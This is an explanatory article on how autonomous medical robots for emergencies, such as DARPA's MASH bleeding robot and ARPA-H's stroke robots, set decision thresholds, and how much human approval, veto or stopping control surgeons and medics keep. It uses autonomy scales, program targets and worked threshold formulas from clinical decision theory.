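# Human control over decision thresholds in autonomous medical robots that act in emergencies

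## What is a decision threshold in a medical robot, and who can set it?

A medical robot is a programmable machine that positions or moves instruments to diagnose, treat or assist a patient. Most surgical robots only reproduce or steady a surgeon's hand movements. Some carry out part of a treatment by themselves, which requires a rule for turning measurements into actions. A decision threshold is the value in that rule, either of a measurement or of an estimated probability, at which the robot changes what it does. The choice of threshold matters most in an emergency, when delay itself harms the patient, because nobody may have time to correct a bad choice.

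Take an imaginary robot at the bedside of someone who has just come out of a car crash. It holds an ultrasound probe against the abdomen, and it has an instrument that can press on a bleeding vessel or seal it. Every few seconds its software estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding internally. The robot can then treat, keep scanning, call a surgeon or halt. Which of these happens depends on numbers of different kinds:

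- The action threshold is the decision threshold above which the device treats the patient. Suppose the developer (the company or team that designs the device and is answerable for its software) has put it at 0.90. A patient with an estimate of 0.93 gets treatment, and a patient at 0.85 gets another scan.
- The handover threshold is the level of uncertainty or difficulty at which the device passes the decision to a person. Two scans in a row might give 0.95 and 0.55. If the rule allows a spread of 0.20 at most, the robot calls a surgeon, however high the latest estimate is.
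- The stop limit is a bound on force, position, dose or time that halts the device whatever else it has decided. If the probe presses harder than the permitted force, the motors stop, even at an estimate of 0.99.

These values are invented, but real thresholds work the same way. If the action threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.80, the robot puts an instrument into the abdomen of the patient at 0.85 instead of taking another scan, even though its sensors, arm and estimation software haven't changed. The action threshold hardly matters if the handover threshold is very strict, because nearly every hard case then goes to a person, but it determines what happens in almost every case if the handover threshold is lax.

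Some of this exists in hardware. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research machine that stitched the bowel of an anaesthetised pig. A force sensor between its arm and its tool makes it possible to limit the tension on the thread, which is a stop limit or close to one. Deciding whether and how to treat bleeding is much harder. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) sorts surgical tasks into five classes of complexity and gives stopping acute bleeding as its example of the hardest class. Stopping acute bleeding requires clinical and anatomical knowledge and a projection of what will happen next, whereas suturing, one class lower, requires an understanding of the present scene.

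### Autonomy levels

Writers usually describe how much a medical robot does by itself with an autonomy level, a grade from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* because self-driving vehicles had one and medical robots did not. They offered it as "one possible framework", and most later writers have built on it.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | Example |
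|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | A remotely operated arm that scales down the surgeon's motion |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or constrains movement | Keeps continuous control | An arm that resists entry into a forbidden region |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task | Starts the task, watches, steps in if needed | Stitching where the surgeon has indicated |
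| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy and carries it out | Selects or approves the strategy | A powered artificial leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon", which Yang and colleagues considered science fiction |

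The robot that treats bleeding could operate at several levels of this scale, and its action threshold of 0.90 would have a different effect at each. At level 2, the surgeon has already decided to treat, so the threshold is at most a cross-check. At level 3, the robot proposes treatment on a screen when its estimate exceeds 0.90. At level 4, it starts moving the instrument while a doctor watches. Predicting what the robot will do therefore requires knowing both the threshold, which affects how readily it treats, and the level, which determines what happens when an estimate crosses that threshold.

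Descriptions of the upper levels also differ on what supervision means. Yang and colleagues wrote that at levels 1 to 4 the treating physician is still in control "to a significant extent". *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scale to surgery and found no robot above level 3 among the 49 it graded. It gives the surgeon a smaller role at level 4, where the surgeon approves the plan and may intervene, but the robot must be able to finish even if the surgeon never does. Its definition includes a handover threshold: when the robot's uncertainty exceeds the limits for guaranteed safety, it may pass control to the surgeon temporarily or request more input. Because the robot must also be able to finish without the surgeon, it needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the robot in the bleeding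 example should then treat anyway, hold pressure and wait, or withdraw.

Nagy and Haidegger see the need for handover one level earlier, at level 3. They argue that from this level upwards the system itself has to recognise an unexpected event and then either resolve it or request a handover, so its reaction time starts to matter.

### Four functions in place of one grade

In its 2017 technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes safety standards for electrical equipment, classified autonomy more finely than a six-level scale does. The report divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. If each function belongs either to a person or to the machine, there are sixteen possible arrangements, and shared functions add more.

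The scheme also shows which step each threshold affects. In the bleeding robot, software monitors the scan and generates the options (press, seal, wait). The action threshold is part of selecting an option, so whoever set it at 0.90 did part of the selecting in advance for every patient the robot examines. The handover threshold returns the selection to a person in doubtful cases, and the stop limit interrupts execution.

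The IEC report offers three methods of classification: descriptive, binary and weighted. Its worked examples range from a bone-shaping robot to the automated external defibrillator, which has a degree of autonomy even though it has no moving arm. The report also advises care with the word "autonomous", since people use it for a high degree of autonomy without saying how high. The report is guidance and is not binding. IEC is developing a successor, *Medical electrical equipment* (TS 80601-4-1), which will use the term "level of autonomy" and will also cover medical software.

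According to Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, one of the IEC report's main messages is that more autonomy does not necessarily increase risk, and reducing it does not necessarily make a robot safer. In the bleeding example, a robot that waits for approval may be more dangerous to the patient than one that does not. But automation can also increase risk. IEC points to aviation, where manufacturers often added automation to reduce risk, yet it contributed to fatal accidents. Chinzei mentions that such accidents can happen when operators lose track of what is going on.

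A single autonomy grade describes bone-milling robots only loosely. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC, which hollows out the thigh bone for a hip implant, at level 2. Lee and colleagues put a later version, renamed TSolution One, at level 3 because its software designs a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) classifies robotic bone milling as a level 4 action. The surgeon has much the same role in all three accounts, settling the plan beforehand and then watching the machine cut.

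Robots at the same level can differ just as much. At level 3, Yang and colleagues include both a surgical robot whose strategy a person must approve and an artificial leg that adjusts without its wearer's direct attention. Among dental robots at level 2, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) separates those that a surgeon first places in the mouth from those that reach the site by themselves. Ficuciello and colleagues give two other level 2 examples, ROBODOC, which operates on bone, and STAR, which operates on bowel. Bone is rigid and stays where the scan showed it, whereas bowel shifts with breathing and blood flow, so STAR's supervisor has to look more often and judge more each time.

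*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable. That would be an improvement, but reports would still need to include the decision threshold as a separate item, because two robots with identical entries under all four headings could have thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 for starting treatment.

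### Who fixes the number, and when

The developer sets most thresholds when designing the robot. IEC addresses its guidance to the manufacturer, whom it expects to deliver a device without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The developer also decides which thresholds anyone else can change. If the robot that treats bleeding has no setting for its action threshold, no hospital or surgeon can change it.

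Machine learning makes it harder to tell where a threshold came from. Ficuciello and colleagues describe robots that block movement into forbidden regions of the body. In simpler systems, the surgeon specifies those regions. In more advanced ones, the software generates the boundaries, sometimes after learning from expert surgeons, and they conclude that the surgeon must then check the robot more often. The developer still shapes a learned boundary by choosing the data and the training method, but nobody may have reviewed and approved the particular value.

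Before a robot reaches a hospital, standards bodies and regulators can also demand evidence for a threshold, set bounds on it or, in principle, prescribe it. IEC 80601-2-77 was the first safety standard specifically for surgical robots. Chinzei, who led the group that drafted it, reported that the draft contained no requirements specific to autonomy because the field needed more experience before anything became mandatory. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the device but does not regulate the practice of medicine, and Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at level 5, and possibly already at level 4, is practising medicine. One solution they suggest is for the FDA to certify the design and the medical profession to license the robot, as it now licenses surgeons. Such a licence would presumably give the profession some say over when a robot treats a patient.

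At installation, the hospital can set the threshold within whatever range the developer allows. A trauma centre with surgeons on duty all night might set the robot that handles bleeding to call for help when it is even slightly uncertain. That setting is of little use to a remote clinic if nobody is there to respond. The hospital also decides who monitors the robot. Under the draft standard that Chinzei describes, an assistant surgeon or a nurse may monitor the robot's arms outside the body, because the main surgeon has to watch the endoscope image.

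Before a procedure, the treating clinician can adjust the robot for the individual patient. Surgeons already approve cutting paths for bone-milling robots, and in laser eye surgery, according to *Surgery 4.0*, they set the parameters before the laser runs its programmed sequence. With the bleeding robot, a surgeon might raise the action threshold for someone whose scars from earlier operations make a needless intervention riskier. Patients also have a say at this stage, through consent. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that the information given to patients may have to include the surgeon's power to override the robot. A patient who refuses the robot in effect sets an action threshold that no estimate can reach, though few patients will ever name a probability. An unconscious crash victim can refuse only through wishes expressed earlier.

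During a procedure, the clinician can adjust only the settings that have a hand or foot control. MicroSure, a robot for repairing tiny blood vessels, has a pedal that lets the surgeon choose how much it scales down hand movements. A similar control could change a decision threshold during treatment, but using it would take time and attention, which are scarce in an emergency.

### Four forms of human control

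People can control such a robot by setting the rule in advance, approving each action, holding a veto, or stopping the machine. If approval is required, the robot waits for a person to agree to each action, whereas under a veto it goes ahead unless a person blocks the action. Stopping the machine is cruder than a veto because it halts everything the robot is doing, even if the patient is still bleeding. A surgeon who only vetoes the sealing of a vessel leaves the robot free to keep scanning or to hold pressure.

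Time separates these forms more sharply than anything else. Let *J* be the time a person needs to read the scan and reach a judgment, and *D* the longest delay the patient can bear without serious harm. Approval delays treatment by at least *J*, so it works only if *J* is no greater than *D*. With a veto, the robot announces its action and waits for a window *W* before it proceeds. The person needs *W* to be at least *J*, and the patient needs *W* to be at most *D*:

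*J* ≤ *W* ≤ *D*

If the surgeon needs thirty seconds to judge the scan and the patient has ten, no veto window is both long enough for the surgeon and short enough for the patient. With a window shorter than thirty seconds, the surgeon would formally have a veto but not meaningful human control, which requires enough time, information and power to make a real judgment. Pressing a stop button takes less thought, but a surgeon who has not had time to judge the scan has little basis for pressing it, and by then the instrument may already be in the vessel. Only a rule set in advance avoids this conflict, because the people who set it can take months to decide.

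Ficuciello and colleagues applied this reasoning to an extreme case, severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weakened and bulging stretch of artery. A robot might stabilise such a patient faster than a surgeon could, and they asked whether the surgeon should then be able to block it. They proposed a further level between 3 and 4, restricted unconditional autonomy, at which a robot plans and performs one limited emergency task that no surgeon can block. They called the question speculative, and no system had reached that level when they wrote. With such a robot, the last human judgment about whether to treat would be made by the people who set the action threshold, without having seen the patient.

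## What can surgical robots do without a surgeon, and which emergencies are they being built for?

In 2019, Ficuciello and colleagues asked whether a surgeon should be able to block a robot that was saving a bleeding patient. No such robot existed then, and hospitals still have none. Commercial surgical robots leave nearly every decision to the surgeon. The best-known autonomous experiments on soft tissue used a few live pigs and some organs from dead ones. Since 2019, however, two US government agencies have included autonomous emergency robots in research programs, one for internal bleeding on the battlefield and one for stroke.

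### Robots on the market

Lee and colleagues reviewed the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of the 49 they graded for autonomy, 86% were at level 1, where the surgeon keeps continuous control. Three (6%) were at level 3, where the robot draws up a strategy for the surgeon to approve. The researchers counted models rather than operations, so their figures don't show how often surgeons use the more autonomous functions.

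Whether anything on the market exceeds level 3 depends partly on who grades it. *Surgery 4.0* puts both laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4. The disagreement matters little for emergencies, because in both procedures the surgeon decides beforehand that the patient needs treatment and what the machine will do. Neither machine uses its own measurements to decide whether to treat, so neither has an action threshold.

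### Experiments on soft tissue

In 2022 STAR, the research robot that stitches bowel, rejoined two ends of the small intestine in four live pigs. The advance was that it worked laparoscopically, with instruments that pass through small incisions. In 2019 Ficuciello and colleagues had already described earlier work by STAR on a live pig. The Compute Optimist's *What If Surgical Expertise Could Be Everywhere?* overlooks that work when it calls the 2022 operation the first autonomous surgery on a live animal.

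Axel Krieger, the roboticist who developed STAR, said its results were significantly better than those of humans doing the same procedure. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own assessment, based on four pigs. The pigs were breathing and their blood was circulating, so the bowel moved much as a patient's would. However, STAR needed markers on the tissue, a highly controlled setting and a predetermined plan, and people had decided in advance that the bowel needed joining, and where.

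Krieger's later robot, the hierarchical surgical robot transformer (SRT-H) of July 2025, has much more freedom. It learned from 17 hours of recorded demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. One part of its software chooses the next step and puts it into words, and another part turns those words into movement. SRT-H also responds to spoken commands, so a person can correct it without taking over the instruments. The researchers tested it on a 17-step stage of gallbladder removal, in which the robot clips and then cuts the duct and artery leading to the organ. It completed every step on all eight pig gallbladders.

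All eight gallbladders came from dead pigs, so there was no bleeding and no breathing. A badly placed clip on the artery would have had no consequences, but in a patient it could start an emergency. Eight is also a small sample. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. STAR operated on living tissue but followed a fixed plan, while SRT-H chose its own steps but worked on dead tissue, so neither experiment shows what a robot does when it has to improvise on a patient who is losing blood.

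Some robots that seem more advanced are less autonomous than either. In July 2026, two humanoid robots from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), both nicknamed Surgie, operated on pigs. Curl (2026) explains in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* that skilled surgeons controlled the robots' movements from outside the room. That puts the robots at or near level 0. They are still relevant to emergencies because, where no surgeon is nearby, a remote surgeon is the main alternative to an autonomous robot, as long as the connection holds.

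Fully autonomous surgery is still a goal. In 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded up to $12 million to a team led by Robert Webster, a mechanical engineer at Vanderbilt University. The team aims to build a robot that can perform an entire operation without human intervention, according to Vanderbilt University's *Quest to develop fully autonomous surgical robot attracts award* (2024).

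### MASH, a robot for bleeding in the torso

The US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has published a much more specific plan for emergencies. In September 2025 it invited proposals for a three-year program called Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH), with a budget of about $32.4 million.

DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025) solicits a robot to treat bleeding inside the torso, where a tourniquet is useless and nobody can press on the wound. It estimates that 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable and that this kind of bleeding contributed to 60% of those, or about one battlefield death in seven. Ultrasound on the battlefield can show that someone is bleeding internally but not where the blood is coming from. Medics can replace lost blood, and someone with advanced training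 can block the main artery of the torso, but after about 90 minutes of blockage the vital organs may not recover. DARPA wants the robot to stop the bleeding for at least 48 hours, long enough to get the patient to a surgeon.

*Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (Willis, 2025), a briefing for prospective bidders by the program's manager, compares treating a wounded soldier with current robotic surgery in hospitals. A patient who has planned robotic surgery has already had several clinic visits, laboratory tests and scans. The patient's blood volume is stable, and the operation can take up to five hours. A wounded soldier arrives without that preparation, is losing blood and needs a rapid repair. The injury may also have distorted the anatomy the robot must navigate.

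DARPA is betting mainly that a robot can locate a bleed without seeing it. A leak changes the pressure and flow in the vessels around it. Software can calculate the signals that a leak at each possible site would produce, then compare them with the measured signals to find the most likely site. Willis considers conventional physical models too slow or too inaccurate for this, and suggests neural networks whose training incorporates the laws of physics. He also cites a 2025 study in pigs by Arshad and colleagues on locating injuries to the aorta from inside the vessel.

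Once the robot has the location of the bleeding, it would reach the site through the blood vessels or small ports in the abdomen and stop the blood loss with existing surgical tools. DARPA allows it to work in stages. It could first slow the blood loss with a quick, crude method, then make a precise repair, and finally check whether the bleeding has restarted.

An earlier project automated a much smaller part of this job. In 2021 Florian Richter and colleagues at UCSD developed a robotic suction tool that detects flowing blood through a camera and removes it. This helps a surgeon see the leak, but someone still has to close it. They tested the detection software on simulated scenes and on video of a real haemorrhage during a thyroid operation, but the complete robot only in an artificial cavity in the laboratory.

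### What the medic may decide

In DARPA's MASH program, a medic will be present, but the software must decide where the bleed is, which treatment to use and whether to treat at all. The medic puts the robot in place, changes its instruments, moves a scanner over the body by hand and gives blood or fluids. The medic may also tell the system how the injury happened and where the wound is. But DARPA's *MASH* (2025), the program's Q&A page, rules out letting the medic decide how to steer a robot inside the vessels or which procedure it should perform. DARPA's *Sensor-guided robots could boost lifesaving combat casualty care* (2025) compares the system's intended ease of use to that of an external defibrillator.

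Willis lists proposals that DARPA will not consider, including those that require the medic to make medical decisions, those that need continuous monitoring by the medic after the procedure, and those that do not pursue "full (Level 5) surgical autonomy". The Level 5 label seems too high, because a level 5 robot on Yang and colleagues' scale performs an entire operation while the person does nothing. A MASH robot would perform one emergency task after somebody else had opened the way into the body, and a surgeon would finish the treatment within a couple of days.

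MASH looks more like the restricted unconditional autonomy that Ficuciello and colleagues placed between levels 3 and 4, except that they imagined a robot nobody could block. DARPA gives the medic "limited oversight", which presumably includes the ability to switch the robot off. But a medic without surgical training would have little basis for doing so. The medic can see that a robot arm is behaving strangely, but probably not that the robot has mistaken an old injury for a fresh bleed. Being able to stop the robot would therefore not amount to meaningful human control over the treatment.

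The arrangement also makes a handover threshold hard to use. In a hospital, a robot that is too uncertain can call a surgeon, but in MASH the only person it can count on is the medic, who may not make the decision. The developer therefore has to choose in advance whether an uncertain robot should scan again, apply a temporary measure or leave the patient alone.

The argument for leaving out the surgeon depends more on the shortage of surgeons than on the need for speed. DARPA assumes that the system could not treat patients in time if their injuries kill in less than 30 minutes. Willis calculates that a leak of 0.012 millilitres per second is fatal in 48 hours. Without treatment, the program's patients would therefore die between half an hour and two days after the injury. Some of that time will pass before the robot is in place, and the patient loses blood throughout. Even so, *D*, the longest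 delay the patient can bear, would often be much longer than *J*, the time a person needs to judge the scan.

So a surgeon could review many of these cases by video, if one were free and the link worked. DARPA is planning for wars in which it cannot count on having a surgeon. A civilian hospital with a surgeon available by video would have much less reason to let the same robot decide alone.

### The targets for MASH

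Teams have to meet one set of targets in the first 24 months and a stricter set in the following 12. Willis gives these figures:

| Task | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Detect bleeding | Positive and negative predictive values above 90% | Both above 95% |
| Locate the source | Correct vessel or organ in more than 90% of cases, and a position at most 1 cm upstream of the true site | No further target |
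| Work fast enough | Complete the inspection within 1 hour | Find and stop the bleeding within 1 hour |
| Stop the bleeding | Show that the tool works when a person positions it | Keep blood loss below 30% of total volume for 48 hours |

The robot's estimate of the leak's position may be slightly upstream of the true position but never downstream, presumably because blocking the artery downstream of the leak would not stop the bleeding.

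The positive predictive value is the share of the system's "bleeding" findings that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of its "no bleeding" findings that are correct. If both are 95%, five in every hundred "bleeding" findings would be false alarms, and five in every hundred "no bleeding" findings would be missed bleeds. A false alarm does not necessarily lead to unnecessary treatment, since the robot still has to find a source before it can close anything. A missed bleed may be more dangerous. DARPA hopes that negative findings will let soldiers return to duty instead of being flown out, because over 10% of those whom the military evacuated for suspected torso bleeding in its wars after 2001 turned out not to have it. Both percentages also depend on how common bleeding is among the test animals, so they will differ in groups of patients where bleeding is more or less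 common.

DARPA asks for positive and negative predictive values of 95%, but each team can choose the threshold at which its robot acts. With a lower threshold, the robot catches more bleeds but usually raises more false alarms, which reduces the positive predictive value. With a higher threshold, it misses more bleeds, which reduces the negative predictive value. No threshold will meet both targets if the detector is poor, but a very good detector will meet them over a range of thresholds, and the developer then decides which error the robot makes more often. DARPA sets the same target for both values, although a needless procedure and a missed bleed are unlikely to do equal harm.

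The 30% limit on blood loss is fairly strict. Only about half the animals would survive the test injuries without treatment, and after an hour the animals will have lost about 20% of their blood. If that loss counts towards the limit, an animal whose bleeding stops at exactly one hour can lose only another 10% over the next 47 hours. DARPA chose 30% because it expects blood and fluids to be scarce in future wars. Willis puts the lethal loss at 40%, or about two litres for a human adult.

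Proving that a system meets the predictive value targets would take many animals, or many separate readings from each. To be 95% confident that more than 95% of its positive findings are correct, testers would need 59 positive findings, all correct. They would need another 59 negative findings, also all correct, to show the same for those. In a smaller trial, a considerably worse system could reach the targets by luck.

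### What success in MASH would leave open

DARPA limits the MASH program to listed vessels and organs in the abdomen and pelvis. Government testers will check that the system can recognise animals with no bleeding, but they will not test it on animals that bleed from anything off the list. Soldiers will also have injuries that are not on the list, and for those MASH will have produced no estimate of how often the system wrongly reports that there is no bleeding.

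The training data are another weak point. DARPA has no trauma data to share with the teams, and it does not allow them to collect new data from people. Willis counts 42 combinations for a robot to learn (seven zones of the body, at least three regions in each and two treatment options) and gives 100 pig models as the threshold for work in live animals. He expects other methods to supply the rest, including simulation, practice on artificial models, altered copies of images and skills learned on other surgical tasks. He estimates that together they could reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of 150,000 to 50 million. This range comes from multiplying the separate reductions from five of the techniques, which assumes that their effects do not overlap, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Even if his estimate is right, the robot will have learned when to treat mostly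 from simulated bleeding and from pigs.

MASH will produce a demonstrator, not a device that medics can use. The demonstrator only has to be portable enough to reach the government's test site, and the teams will deliver only a design for the portable version. All the government's treatment tests use large animals, and research on people and the regulatory submission are out of scope. The robot arm must already be approved for some kind of surgery or be on the way to approval, but the AI software, which decides whether to treat, needs no prior approval to enter the program.

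Willis sketches how companies could later seek FDA authorization, first for a product that finds the bleed and then for one that stops it. If they follow that order, the first product to reach patients would presumably report its finding to a person, who would decide what to do, although MASH excludes that arrangement.

Stopping the bleeding also does not guarantee that the patient lives. The government will run a separate study of what else the animals need to survive the 48 hours, such as fluids, drugs and treatment for contamination from a torn bowel.

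NextGen Defense reported that the first phase would start in summer 2026. On that schedule, that phase would end in mid-2028 and the whole program in 2029. DARPA's program page lists no selected teams, and there seems to be no public confirmation that work has begun.

### Other military projects

DARPA has opened a competition for trauma robots, with $3.5 million in prizes and looser rules on human involvement than MASH. Applications opened on 11 September 2026, and the scored event will run from 20 to 26 March 2027. On the competition page, *Surgical*, DARPA asks for robots that can perform critical tasks autonomously, but also for robots that can work alongside a human surgeon. A team that wants the surgeon to keep making the medical decisions can therefore enter, though it could not have joined MASH.

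A 2026 DARPA call to small companies goes further than MASH in removing people from the scene. DARPA wants swarms of small robots that can drag a casualty to safety, inject drugs or clamp themselves around a limb as a tourniquet, according to Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026). Companies can give their first demonstrations in a laboratory or on a manikin. In the second phase, they would test a prototype on animals, high-fidelity training models or cadavers with fluid pumped through the vessels. The call itself, *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life Saving Interventions*, is aimed especially at helping casualties who cannot treat themselves and have no comrade nearby, so nobody would be there to stop a mistake.

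A mistaken tourniquet is easier to undo than a mistaken operation. Anyone who reaches the casualty can loosen it, and according to the MASH solicitation, the limb is in serious danger only after about two hours. So it may be reasonable to let a swarm act on weaker evidence than a robot that enters the abdomen.

### Stroke

When a clot blocks a large vessel in the brain, a specialist can remove the clot with a catheter threaded through the arteries, a procedure called thrombectomy. ARPA-H estimates that about 12% of the Americans who most need a thrombectomy get one, and that half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced care center. Its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) program will spend up to $175.3 million over five years, mostly on robots that could perform the procedure where no specialist is available.

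Four teams are working on such robots. Siemens Healthineers is adapting commercial components and combining X-ray imaging with software that learns to navigate. Philips is developing a catheter that bends under fluid pressure, Magnendo steers a guidewire with a magnet, and a team led by UCSD is building a soft robot that grows through the vessels like a vine. A fifth team, led by the software company Kitware, will provide a simulated environment for testing all four robots and make its data and software public.

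AIR's robots are still far from use in patients, and none of the program's milestones requires a team to treat a living person. After 24 months, the teams must demonstrate autonomous functions in a benchtop or biological model. After 60 months, they must demonstrate a fully autonomous intervention in a realistic model, an animal or a human cadaver.

The UCSD team is trying to make errors less harmful rather than improve the robot's judgment. Elliot Hawkes, a mechanical engineer at UC Santa Barbara who works on the project, thought five years was too short to train a robot to do safely what surgeons take years to learn. A fairly rigid tool that takes a wrong turn can puncture a vessel and leave the patient worse off than the stroke did. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *Brain Surgery by Autonomous Robot?* (2026), he describes the soft alternative as a robot that "can't hurt you". The soft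 material would in effect act as a stop limit on force that no software error could switch off.

That claim is still a design goal, and it covers only some of the ways a thrombectomy can go wrong. A soft robot could still waste time in the wrong vessel or break off a piece of the clot. But if the team succeeds, a wrong decision to proceed would harm the patient less, so weaker evidence could justify proceeding.

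AIR also funds robots small enough to move through the body without being attached to a catheter. Stanford's device spins through the bloodstream under magnetic control and shrinks the clot. ARPA-H describes it as removing clots autonomously, but in Stanford Robotics Center's *SRC Faculty received ARPA-H award for AI-powered micro medical robot research*, surgeons place and guide it. Both descriptions could be right if the surgeon chooses the destination and the device does the rest, which would be closer to level 2 than to a robot that works alone. A team at Berkeley is building a crawling robot for the sinuses and the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, where it would take tissue samples or relieve pressure.

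ARPA-H wants the robot to perform the procedure without direct human input, but its announcement does not require the robot to decide which patients need it. A doctor could therefore look at the brain scan, from another city if necessary, and approve the thrombectomy before the robot starts. ARPA-H estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. If that rate is constant, a doctor who takes thirty seconds to approve the procedure adds about two days of disability for the average patient, while an hour's transfer to another hospital adds 234. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from having a robot in the nearest hospital, and letting it start without approval adds much less unless no doctor can be reached quickly.

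## How is the threshold for acting in an emergency chosen?

A robot's action threshold sets the balance between harming patients who did not need treatment and treating others too late. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm on average. Their formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting for somebody better qualified, which matters a great deal in an emergency, but a few lines of algebra can add it.

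### Benefit against harm

Let *p* be the probability that a patient is bleeding internally. Let *B* be the benefit of treatment to a patient who is bleeding, meaning the difference between the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. Let *H* be the harm of treatment to a patient who is not bleeding, on the same scale. Treating patients with probability *p* gains *pB* per patient on average and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. Treatment is worthwhile if *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

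*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *B* is 10 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The robot should treat many patients who are probably not bleeding, because failing to treat a bleed is ten times as bad as intervening needlessly. These values and those in the examples that follow are illustrative.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which shows that only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters. That ratio can therefore be calculated from any chosen threshold. When no surgeon is coming, the imaginary bedside robot's action threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if a needless intervention is nine times as bad as an untreated bleed. A developer who chooses 0.90 builds that ratio into the robot, perhaps without ever having thought about it.

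In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) recommend working backwards at the bedside too, because doctors often find it impossible to put numbers on harms and benefits. If a patient has a 20% chance of needing treatment, the doctor can decide whether to treat by judging only whether under-treating would be at least four times as bad as over-treating.

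Both *p* and *B* must refer to the same condition. Suppose half of all bleeding patients would survive without treatment, as Willis expects of the animals in MASH. If *p* is the probability of any bleeding, *B* must be an average that includes those survivors, but if *p* is the probability of fatal bleeding, *B* is twice as large. A developer who combines the probability of fatal bleeding with the average *B* counts the chance of survival twice and gets a threshold of 0.09 instead of the correct 0.05. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this double counting is common in medicine because doctors often define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent.

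### The cost of waiting for a surgeon

Now suppose that a surgeon who is never wrong will decide after time *t*, when the benefit of treatment has fallen from *B* to *B*(*t*). Waiting gains *pB*(*t*) on average and harms nobody who isn't bleeding. Acting at once gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Acting at once is therefore better if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* − *B*(*t*))

What counts now is only the part of the benefit that the patient loses by waiting. With *B* = 10 and *H* = 1 as before:

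- If no surgeon will ever come, *B*(*t*) is 0 and the threshold is 0.09.
- If waiting costs six tenths of the benefit, the threshold is 0.14.
- If waiting costs a tenth of the benefit, the threshold is 0.5.

The same robot should therefore have a much higher action threshold in a hospital with a surgeon on call than at a remote aid station, even for identical patients. A single threshold for both places will be wrong in at least one of them. The threshold of 0.90 looks more sensible here than it did before, and it would be right if waiting reduced the benefit by about 1%.

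Delay that has already happened raises the threshold instead, because the robot must be more certain before giving a treatment that can achieve less. If the robot reaches the patient late, when treatment can gain only 4 instead of 10, and no surgeon is coming, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.20. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) shows this effect in Protos, a medical decision program that Horvitz and colleagues first described in 1989.

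Protos also limited its calculation time, refining its probability only while the expected gain from a better estimate exceeded the harm from the delay. In one simulated case, the patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem or a minor reaction. Protos calculated for 20 seconds when delay was very harmful and for 40 seconds when it was less so. Similarly, a robot should take another scan only if the result could change its decision enough to justify the lost time.

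### A surgeon who makes mistakes

Surgeons are sometimes wrong, which makes waiting less attractive. In *Time-Critical Action*, a study of decisions about trauma patients, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) include these errors in what they call the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis. They weight each action people might take after the delay by its probability, instead of assuming people will choose the best one.

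For the bleeding robot, let *s* be the surgeon's sensitivity, the share of bleeding patients whom the surgeon correctly treats. Let *c* be the surgeon's specificity, the share of other patients whom the surgeon correctly leaves alone. Waiting now gains *psB*(*t*) and costs (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H*, because the surgeon will treat some patients needlessly too. Comparing this with acting at once gives

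*p* > *cH* / (*cH* + *B* − *sB*(*t*))

If *s* and *c* are both 0.9 and waiting costs a tenth of the benefit, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

Calling a fallible surgeon can also be worse than leaving the patient alone. In this example, when the probability of bleeding is below about 0.01, the surgeon's false alarms do more harm than the few correct treatments do good. The surgeon in effect serves as a test in an emergency, and Pauker and Kassirer found the same pattern for laboratory tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test.

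| Cost of waiting | Treat at once if the surgeon is never wrong | Treat at once if the surgeon is right 90% of the time | Leave alone if the surgeon is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the benefit | Above 0.50 | Above 0.32 | Below 0.01 |
| Six tenths of the benefit | Above 0.14 | Above 0.12 | Below 0.03 |
| Nobody comes | Above 0.09 | Above 0.09 | Below 0.09 |

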